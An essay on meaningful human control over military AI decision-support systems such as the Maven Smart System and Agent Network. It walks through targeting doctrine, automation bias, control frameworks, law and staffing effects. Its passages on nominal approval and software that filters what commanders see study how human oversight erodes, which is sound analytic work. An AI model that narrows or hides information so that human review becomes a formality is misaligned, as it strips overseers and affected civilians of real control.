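# Meaningful human control of AI decision support in military command, and its effect on staffing and cognitive load

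## Decision-support AI in a military headquarters

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or options, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces now use such systems in their headquarters to pick out possible targets in satellite images, merge intelligence from many sources onto one map and draft plans, while a human commander still formally makes the decisions. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time, understanding and authority to shape those decisions and answer for them. Whether a commander has these depends heavily on the preparation done before a decision, which has traditionally been the staff's job.

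### The staff and its running estimates

Commanders have staffs because no one person can keep up with everything a military decision depends on, such as where the enemy is, which units have fuel, which roads can carry a tank and what the law allows. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes this arrangement as a division of mental labour, in which each officer holds part of the information and gives judgements to the commander. In a US Army headquarters, the main sections are numbered (G-2 for intelligence, G-3 for operations, G-4 for logistics), and specialists such as engineers and a military lawyer work alongside them.

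The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) lets trusted staff officers make routine decisions within the commander's stated intent, so that the commander can focus on the few that matter most. The Army writes that masses of data "are worse than meaningless data" because they distract staffs from what is relevant.

Each section produces a running estimate for its own area. Army doctrine defines this as "the continuous assessment of the current situation". The section continually updates it to judge whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is feasible. A logistics estimate might contain a fact (two days of fuel on hand), an assumption (the bridge stays open) and a conclusion (the brigade can attack tomorrow but probably not the day after).

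Three Army majors and an analyst who train division headquarters report in *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need. Officers brief vehicle counts and supply figures, and their templates put the conclusions last. Some commanders contribute to the problem because they cannot or will not say what they need to know. The trainers recommend that staffs brief the conclusion and keep the supporting figures ready for anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

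Any summary, whether by an officer or a program, gives the commander a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. If an officer wrote the summary, the commander can ask for that reasoning and judge how well the officer defends it.

The estimates feed a seven-step planning procedure. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, war-games each against the enemy's likely reactions and compares them against weighted criteria. The commander approves one at step six, and the staff then writes the orders. The commander gives guidance along the way, but by the time of this visible choice, the staff has largely settled which plans exist and how they score. Staffs narrowed commanders' options in this way long before AI.

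### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's main platform for this work grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Two products now share the name. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs NGA Maven, a computer vision system. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it detects and labels objects in images and video and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is a wider platform that takes in those detections and much other data. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) lists readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts among the system's inputs.

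The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and public demonstrations, so it is a better guide to the system's capabilities than to its performance.

The first step is detection, in which computer-vision models search satellite imagery and put a yellow box around anything they identify as a possible target. A commercial satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

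The platform then fuses sources by placing radar, intercepted signals, drone video and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a given target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action.

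CSIS concludes that all this can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its supporting figures measure speed, output and headcount, not judgement.

Use of the system is expanding, but the number of users is uncertain. Breaking Defense quotes NGA's director as saying that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025. CSIS attributes the same number to the Maven Smart System and estimates that it has grown to roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that users double every six months. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the system is spreading from intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Other staff sections cover these subjects in their own running estimates. Officers who once worked from separate records may come to share the same screen, and a wrong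 entry there would reach all of them.

### One possible target, from detection to strike

Suppose a satellite image shows trucks outside a warehouse on the edge of a town. The building could be an ammunition depot or a food distributor. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for American joint operations, divides the targeting cycle into six phases, and the warehouse would go through them roughly as follows.

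In the first phase, the commander sets objectives, such as cutting the enemy's ammunition supply, along with priorities and rules about who may approve what. No specific target, such as a warehouse, has been identified yet.

Most of the sorting happens in the second phase, target development. NGA Maven labels the trucks, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. If the site looks promising, someone nominates it and opens an electronic folder for its intelligence, operational and legal information. The Maven Smart System can bring up earlier images and intercepted signals from the same place. Analysts then assess how much the enemy's supply system depends on the warehouse, how fast the enemy could replace it and what reserves exist elsewhere. After that, the warehouse goes on a list of candidates.

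Two further checks, vetting and validation, may follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the building is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, arguing that vetting everything would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. Validation is the firmer check, in which a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when force is permissible. A separate no-strike list names places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, but it can help the warehouse only if someone has added the warehouse to it.

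A validated target joins the joint target list, or a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. A component of the force, such as the air component, can then nominate it for a particular period, and the commander or a delegate approves a prioritized list.

Phase three is matching weapons to the target, which draws on the software's ranking of available aircraft. In phase four, commanders decide and assign forces. In phase five, the chosen unit plans and flies the mission. Phase six is damage assessment, during which the Maven Smart System shows surveillance of the site. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the system can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so that the next round begins from the software's output.

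The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which leaves time for folders and boards. If the trucks start to drive away, the headquarters may switch to dynamic targeting, which handles opportunities that arise during the current day's operations and uses shorter steps: find, fix, track, target, engage. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected object, compares the weapons nearby and orders the strike, all on the same screen. People still confirm labels, sit on the validation board and approve the list, but they work from folders and maps that software has helped to fill.

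### Agent Network, and where autonomous weapons begin

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project, which it says covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

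The main addition seems to be that the agents, which scan all the time, can present a commander with an option he or she had not asked for. In the Maven demonstrations, an officer first clicks on a detection or types a question. The announcement promises testing and oversight but does not explain how the agents select the findings that deserve a commander's attention. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence official who was enthusiastic but acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was not directly involved in Agent Network and was describing the many agents that Pentagon offices are now building for themselves.

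The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which is the usual distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system produces a recommendation, and a person must act on it before any attack takes place.

The line between software that supports a decision and software that makes it is clear at the moment of attack but much less clear earlier on. Software that reduces thousands of detections to a ranked list has already done some selecting, in the ordinary sense of the word. It counts as decision support because a person approves an item from the list, so the distinction means little if that person's review is poor.

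### Terms for what can go wrong in the review

Researchers have a handful of terms for how people cope with machine advice, and the warehouse can illustrate most of them.

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An officer with situational awareness sees trucks, understands that soldiers are loading shells and expects the convoy to leave by dusk. A yellow box marking the trucks on a screen helps the officer see them, but understanding the activity and anticipating the departure require more than the box.

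Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. It is high for a watch officer who follows three radio channels while reading a target folder. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives two aims for AI in command: to reduce the cognitive burden on soldiers and to enable "human decisions at machine speed". These aims can conflict. If software halves the work on each target but the headquarters then handles ten times as many, the load goes up. Breaking Defense reports an Army vision of units that make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while twenty officers dividing the decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per decision.

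Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the officer approves the warehouse as a target because the label reads "ammunition", although a photograph in the folder shows sacks of flour. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a missile launcher stands in plain view at a second site, but no analyst looks because the software flagged nothing there. Klare uses "automation bias" for growing reliance on AI in general, which is too broad, because heavy reliance is not a bias when the system's accuracy warrants it.

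The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, an analyst who once saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher might overrule it from then on, with worse results. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, lists both distrust of valid machine output and surrender to automation bias under high stress as risks of automating staff work. A warning that reduces one of these risks may well increase the other.

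A headquarters wants its staff to have calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more or less depending on how accurate it is in the situation at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept vehicle detections in open desert at noon but check each one in a crowded town. Staff need experience to learn where the system fails, but the system keeps changing. Anthropic's model Claude did Maven's language work until the Pentagon moved to drop it in 2026, after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. What officers learned about Claude's weaknesses may not apply to a replacement.

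Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Approval is nominal when the procedure includes it but the commander lacks the time or information needed to change the outcome. Haste can cause this, but it can also happen to a careful commander. Suppose the commander reads everything in the folder on a warehouse, but the only report of a food market next door was left out because a program ranked it low. Human staffs have always left things out too, but a commander can question the officer who did the filtering, and several sections with separate sources had some chance of noticing the gap. When software has chosen what the commander sees, it is unclear how much of the decision is still the commander's.

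## What meaningful human control requires when software prepares the decision

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised it around 2013, shortly before diplomats in Geneva began talks on such weapons. The group wanted to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer turns on a red light takes part in every attack, but the result would be the same if the computer were wired straight to the gun. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

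Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that the problem of meaningful human control extends to decision-support systems, even though a person has to act on what they produce. The team, which works at the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of software that only labels contacts as friendly or hostile. The software doesn't fire weapons, but someone further down the chain may well use force because of the label.

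In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that requiring meaningful human control is not redundant, even when a human always takes the final decision. They give people three roles in the use of weapons: catching the machine's mistakes as a fail-safe, being accountable, and making the moral choice. Time pressure, too much information and pressure from superiors can all prevent a person from catching mistakes, leaving only "a procedural façade of control".

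A headquarters can fill one of the three roles without filling the others. An officer who signs without looking can still be held accountable but does not act as a fail-safe. Researchers call such an officer a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The officer takes the blame for a fault in the system's design that he or she never had a chance to correct.

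### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for actions they guide in response to reasons, to systems made up of people and machines. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a group at Delft that includes van den Hoven, sets out the two resulting conditions, called tracking and tracing.

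Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The Delft group compares this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, someone who always takes the better-paid job tracks money, whatever they say about the work.

The same test applies to the warehouse from the targeting example, which might hold ammunition or food. A food market next door is a reason for caution. The test is whether adding the market, with everything else unchanged, would delay, change or stop the nomination. If so, the system tracks that reason. "The system" here includes the staff, so the software needs no moral sense of its own. A crude truck detector can be part of a system that tracks civilian harm, provided that people with the right information can intervene before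 the strike.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it to have a proper moral and technical understanding of how it behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have. This is a modest requirement. On a generous reading, an engineer at the supplier could satisfy it without ever hearing of the warehouse, even if the commander who approves the strike understood nothing about the software.

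Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add four properties that designers can work with. The properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, designers, philosophers and others, so they are proposals rather than experimental findings. The two worked cases are automated cars and hiring, and the hiring case closely resembles the work of a headquarters. Software scores recorded job interviews, the employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists those who passed without explaining the scores. The employer can study every name on the list carefully and still learn nothing about the applicants the software dropped.

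One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. The Delft group wants the specification to cover where a system ought to operate as well. A detector trained on vehicles in open desert will still run on images of a town, so somebody has to decide whether to use it there.

People and software also need compatible representations of the situation. A program may use the label "depot" for a building that resembles the depots in its training images, but an officer is likely to read the word as a claim about what is inside.

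The group's third property is that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. This partly fixes the weakness in tracing, because an engineer's understanding of the software is no longer enough if a commander who lacks that understanding is blamed. The last property is an explicit link between what the software does and the actions of people who know they are morally responsible. An analyst who confirms a truck label believing that this only improves the detector does not provide that link, even if the log records the analyst's name.

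### Choices that are informed and in time

Under a more practical definition from researchers in NATO working groups, humans have control if they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to bring about a desired effect or prevent an unwanted one. Boardman and McNeish explain and build on this definition in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Both work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory but do not write on the ministry's behalf.

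An earlier NATO team broke control down into six dimensions:

- freedom to choose among all the possible courses of action
- the ability to change how the system behaves, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand
- time to take in information, decide and intervene
- an accurate enough understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and why it recommends what it does
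- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

The team treats each of these as a matter of degree. That makes the list easier to use than tracking and tracing, because an examiner can time an officer at work, or ask the officer to predict what the software will do with a new image. The list does not specify how much of each is enough, or whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

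Freedom of choice is the condition that decision support makes difficult to meet. The NATO wording refers to all the courses of action available, but officers who receive three candidate plans can choose freely only among those three. They cannot choose a fourth plan that the software discarded unless they know to ask for it.

Amoroso and colleagues go further on checking advice. They start from a 2021 International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position on autonomous weapons, which requires that people be able to judge whether a weapon will strike only lawful targets and be able to intervene. They argue that the main danger with decision support is that software distorts what people believe. Their "extended" version therefore requires that decision-makers be able to assess whether the software's picture of the world is accurate, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, evaluate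 the likely effects of acting on it and filter the advice.

To assess whether software is right, an officer normally needs something other than that software, such as a second source or an analyst who has seen the raw image. An officer with an excellent summary might meet NATO's standard for being well informed but still fail the extended standard because they have no way to check the summary.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why time may be short. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. They doubt that AI will give leaders longer to think by detecting launches sooner, as some officials hope. Even a very accurate detector may occasionally give a false alarm, which could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify every alarm. Verification could take as much time as the software saved,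 or more.

In other cases the shortage of time is induced, meaning that superiors press people to keep up with the software. The paper's example is Israel's reported use of Lavender and similar programs in Gaza. A headquarters can ease an induced shortage by approving fewer targets a day, whereas an inherent shortage has no such remedy because nobody can slow a missile.

The distinction is harder to apply in a war between two well-equipped armies. A commander who expects the enemy to decide in two minutes will treat that limit as a fact about the battlefield, while a critic will see it as the product of an arms race in which the commander's own side is taking part. Both have a point, and much of the disagreement about speed is about which shortages of time a headquarters is free to refuse.

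### Rival standards

Some officials think a commander's approval is enough for meaningful human control. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a report for Danish defence officials, quotes a 2023 announcement from the US First Army about using AI to mobilise large forces. Software would work out the consequences of many possible decisions in advance and recommend the best three or four. According to the announcement, "The commander still makes the decisions", but gets to them much faster.

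This view is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Commanders have always chosen among a few plans that other people prepared, and nobody concluded that their staffs were in command. A rule that identifies one officer with the power to refuse also has a clarity that the word "meaningful" lacks. Boardman and McNeish cite a complaint, shared by several governments, that the term is too ambiguous to make good law or policy and has no unifying theory.

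The approval rule establishes who answers for the decision, but not that this person could have made a different one. The comparison with a human staff is also imperfect, since officers can explain what they left out. "Best" in the First Army's description depends on criteria that somebody chose. If the commander knows those criteria and can change them, choosing among three plans may be real control. Otherwise, an important part of the decision was made earlier without the commander's involvement.

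The Pentagon uses a different standard. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that what is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and that a person can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding where, when, how and why to use a weapon. There is a good argument for this, since a gunner who steers every shell by hand may still hit the wrong house. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea has already made the most important judgement about its use without steering it.

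The standard is weak because it requires what is "appropriate" without setting a minimum amount of time or information. It also governs what a design must allow, not what happens when officers are busy, so an interface can offer ten layers of supporting evidence that an officer has no time to open.

Two groups of authors would replace control with command. In military usage, command includes responsibility, authority and leadership, while control is the narrower task of overseeing execution. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They draw instead on mission command, in which a leader states an operation's purpose and limits and trusts subordinates to work out the details.

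Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to do this for autonomous systems that work too fast, or too slowly, for human attention. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would sign an "advance control directive" authorising certain actions in certain future circumstances. Before signing, they would study the system at length in trials and in simulations that slow fast systems down enough for people to follow each decision. Devitt presents this as a method that still needs development and leaves the legal details to others. The analogy is imperfect because patients consent to what will happen to their own bodies, whereas a commander authorises harm to people who have no say.

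The idea of command suits robots better than software that gives advice, because an officer who reads a recommendation has not delegated a task. It fits the Pentagon's Agent Network better, because a commander who uses the network has delegated the search for options. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to notice when their orders no longer serve it. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No".

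### The warehouse in thirty seconds and in thirty minutes

Suppose the warehouse nomination reaches an officer with the authority to approve it. Software has labelled the trucks and described the building as an ammunition depot in its summary. One photograph in the folder shows sacks of flour, but the software left out the report of a food market next door because it ranked the report low.

In the first version, the officer has thirty seconds. She reads the summary, glances at the main image, sees that the site is not on the no-strike list and approves. In the second version, she has thirty minutes. She opens every photograph, finds the flour and calls the analyst who confirmed the label. The analyst admits to looking only at the trucks. The officer also asks for yesterday's images and has the lawyer read the folder.

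| Requirement | Thirty seconds | Thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to change the outcome | Only if the error is obvious | Yes |
| Understanding of the situation | No, she has the summary and one image | Partly, she knows about the flour but not the market |
| Understanding of the system | Only what she learned beforehand | Much the same |
| Freedom of choice | In practice, approve or reject | She can also send the folder back or ask for other options |
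| Means to check the software | No | Yes for the label, no for what the software left out |
| Tracking | Neither the flour nor the market affects the decision | The flour affects it, the market does not |
| Tracing | Depends on who understands the software | Depends on who understands the software |
| Responsibility in proportion to control | No | Better, but she would still answer for the missing report |

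The extra time turns a nominal approval into a review that can stop a bad strike, and in this case it probably does. But two rows hardly change. An officer cannot learn how a detector behaves over towns from half an hour with a folder, so understanding of the system has to come from training and test results. The officer also will not find out about the market without asking someone with a separate source, such as the civil affairs section, what else stands on that street.

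A short approval can also be sound. Suppose three analysts spent two days on the warehouse, looking for civilian activity and arguing about the flour, and the officer followed their work. On the third morning she only needs to confirm that nothing has changed, which may take thirty seconds. Approval time alone is therefore a poor measure of control. It is more useful to ask how much human work went into this particular target before the approval, and whether the officer had reason to rely on that work.

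Headquarters will still be tempted to use short reviews, because in a ten-hour shift one officer could approve 20 targets at thirty minutes each, or 1,200 at thirty seconds each.

### Why control may have to act earlier

An officer cannot weigh a report that never reached her, however careful she is. Annett and Giordano (2026), who work at the US National Defense University but give their own views, write in *Losing the Loop* that as software becomes more capable, people increasingly choose among "machine-curated options", so the range of choice has narrowed before any review begins. They say early intelligence systems have already shown this, but give no figures. They define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the point of decision or through "upstream design authority".

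Setting a threshold is the clearest example of such authority. A detection model gives each building a score, and somebody sets the score above which a building goes on the list. In an invented example, an area has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are ammunition depots. With a strict threshold, the model finds 80 of the depots and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 buildings, or 1 percent. The list has 179 entries, and 55 percent of them are wrong. With a looser threshold, the model finds 95 depots but wrongly flags 495 of the other buildings, or 5 percent. The list then has 590 entries, and 84 percent of them are wrong.

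Whoever set the threshold decided how many depots the list would miss and how many innocent buildings it would include, any of which could be struck after one careless approval. That choice also limited how long an officer could spend on each entry. If the headquarters can give the list ten hours of an officer's time, each entry gets about three minutes and twenty seconds under the strict threshold and about one minute under the loose one. The officer reviewing the list may not know that a threshold was applied.

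People can also exercise control through the data. The training images largely determine which buildings the model confuses, and the reports fed into the platform determine whether it could contain any information about a market. Someone with authority over the data could require that reports of civilian activity near a nominated site always go into the folder, whatever the ranking, which would help more in the warehouse case than another half-hour of reading.

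Rules of engagement can have a similar effect without any change to the software. A commander might forbid strikes on software-nominated buildings in a town unless two independent kinds of source support the nomination, or might reserve all such approvals for a higher level. Boardman and McNeish list rules of engagement among many ways to exercise control, along with procurement requirements, interface design, testing, training data and user training. They add that live supervision is sometimes impossible because the enemy has cut communications or the systems are too fast or too many for people to follow. In those cases, limits set beforehand may be the only control available.

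Meaningful human control depends heavily on how specific the instructions are. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe weapons that differ in how much they leave undecided. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound leaves more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. Instructions to decision-support software vary in the same way. "List every vehicle longer than ten metres on this road" leaves far less to interpretation than "Show me what deserves my attention."

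Van Diggelen and colleagues also propose a strict rule that machines may carry out moral decisions people have already made but may not make any themselves. They interpret this as ruling out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Taken literally, that would forbid most decision support, since a ranked list is meant to influence what the commander does. The strict rule seems better suited to weapons. Hepworth and colleagues note that any information, even a plain map, can influence a decision, so influence alone does not show that people have lost control. A more workable test is whether people with the right authority chose the criteria the software uses to select and rank, and can change them.

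People who set limits in advance have more time to deliberate than people who decide on the spot, but they know less about the situation in which the limits will apply. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand, while leaving room for adjustment at the last minute.

Responsibility may also be spread among so many people that no one can be held to account. If an engineer chose the training images, a data officer set the threshold, a lawyer approved the rules and a commander signed, each can say, fairly truthfully, that someone else took the decisive step. The word "or" in Annett and Giordano's definition makes this worse if read as a free choice, because a headquarters could then cite control at the design stage whenever the approval stage involved no real control. Annett and Giordano do not seem to intend that reading, as they want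 involvement to be active and informed at every level of autonomy. Earlier control seems strongest as an addition to a competent review, with a named person responsible for each setting and a way for the reviewing officer to get the setting changed.

### What binds commanders

The duty to take precautions in attack is the rule that bears most directly on the approving officer. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, refrain if the expected harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that the law of war requires feasible precautions.

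"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for checking. If the trucks are about to drive off with shells for a battery firing on a town, thirty seconds of checking may be all that is feasible. If the warehouse will still be there next week, an officer would struggle to explain why it was not feasible to open a photograph. An induced shortage of time is a weaker excuse than an inherent one, at least for the superiors who induced it. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that existing law can support a requirement of meaningful human control over decision support.

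Other governments interpret the law as requiring less. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human judgement and control in a UN report on autonomous weapons create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. Both sides therefore appeal to existing law but disagree about how much it requires.

Lawyers usually assess an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive information about how a decision-support system was trained and tested, and about its risks, so that they can meet this standard. That seems right, but a commander may still act reasonably on a misleading folder. The commander would then tend to be cleared under the standard, which was never meant for judging the person who set the software's ranking.

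Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Such a review might fill the gap, but Trabucco and Larsen report that it is unsettled whether the duty covers decision-support systems. They describe a proposal by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who would consider, among other things, whether a system could undermine compliance with the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions and whether it provides "actionable intelligence" or merely presents information. By these criteria, a platform that detects a warehouse, labels it a depot and ranks aircraft to strike it would probably need a review, while a plain map display might not.

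The 2023 version of the US Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. It does mention some functions that amount to decision support. A semi-autonomous weapon may cue possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to engage. Oddly, the directive therefore covers a program that ranks targets inside a missile battery, but apparently not one that ranks the same targets on a headquarters screen as part of a platform that is not itself a weapon.

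The directive's definitions were under dispute in the summer of 2026. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for an update and observed that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Redefining that term would not by itself bring headquarters software under the directive, because the exclusion depends on what counts as a weapon.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, does include decision-support systems among military AI capabilities. It calls for training so that the people who use or approve these capabilities understand their limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It addresses the situation of the officer with the warehouse folder more directly than the other texts do, but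 it is not legally binding.

The UN talks have also produced wording on automation bias. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A one-line clause in the December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The text also provides for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that has replaced "meaningful human control" in the group's work. Measures towards it include a human assessment of legal obligations and limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Under the text, states should also train the people responsible and give them interfaces they can understand.

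All this applies only to autonomous weapons, so the clause on automation bias leaves out the officers who review machine advice all day.

Negotiators continued to revise the text in 2026. The ICRC (2026) described the August draft's measures on human judgement and control as practical operational guidance. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a UN preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but not a full reflection of the progress made in the talks.

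Those negotiations did not begin. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) covers the convention's review conference through its last night in November. A majority had backed talks on a binding protocol, but by half past three in the morning "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Any one state can still block a binding text. Even if states adopt one, it would not cover the Maven Smart System unless they also widen the definition, because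 an officer acts between the system's list and the strike.

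## Why fewer staff can mean more judgement per person

An officer still reviews the software's list before a strike, so control depends partly on how many items that officer has to judge in a day. Decision support tends to increase that number because it shortens the time needed to produce a recommendation far more than the time needed to judge one. A headquarters that can produce recommendations quickly is likely to produce more of them, employ fewer people, or do both.

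### Producing gets faster than judging

In a hypothetical headquarters, four analysts each need four hours to build a target folder, so together they finish eight in an eight-hour day. One officer spends 15 minutes judging whether to approve each folder, which takes two hours a day and leaves the rest for other duties. Then software cuts the building time to 15 minutes. The headquarters moves three analysts elsewhere, and the remaining one produces 32 folders a day. The team has shrunk from five people to two, but the officer now has eight hours of judging to do each day, four times as much as before.

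The headquarters could have used the same software to allow more time for each folder. If it had kept to eight folders a day, the officer could have spent an hour on each. If it had kept all four analysts and assigned three to checking, each of the 32 folders would have had 45 minutes of an analyst's attention before it reached the officer. But a commander with too few staff and a long list of possible targets has obvious reasons to choose volume.

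Software also speeds up judgement, for example by fetching yesterday's images in seconds. The officer must still consider what else the images might show, what the folder leaves out and whether the strike is worth the harm. A summary shortens her reading, but she also has to check the summary.

Some evidence fits this account. In an Air Force trial that Richards and Arrington describe, software drafted courses of action in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Those times don't include judging the plans, and experienced planners still had to finish the software's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI, mostly narrow tools that help people process data, has significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran. At least some of the time saved therefore seems to have gone into more strikes. In an often-quoted comparison, about 20 people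 matched the targeting output of some 2,000, which, taken at face value, would mean a hundredfold rise in output per person.

### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave operators with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They tend to automate the easy work first, and the hard work that remains becomes harder because operators get less practice and know less about what the plant is doing.

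Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant lacks that feel and must act on very little information. An officer who no longer keeps the map may have the same problem. Plotting units by hand is dull, but the officer who does it knows, for example, that one battalion has not reported since dawn.

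Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check computers. An organisation automates a decision because the computer can make it faster and consider more factors. The person checking it cannot redo the work at that speed, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is only partly true of a targeting cell, where an officer could not recompute a ranking that draws on dozens of sources but could recognise sacks of flour in a photograph.

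The burden of checking a computer may even outweigh the benefit of its help. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

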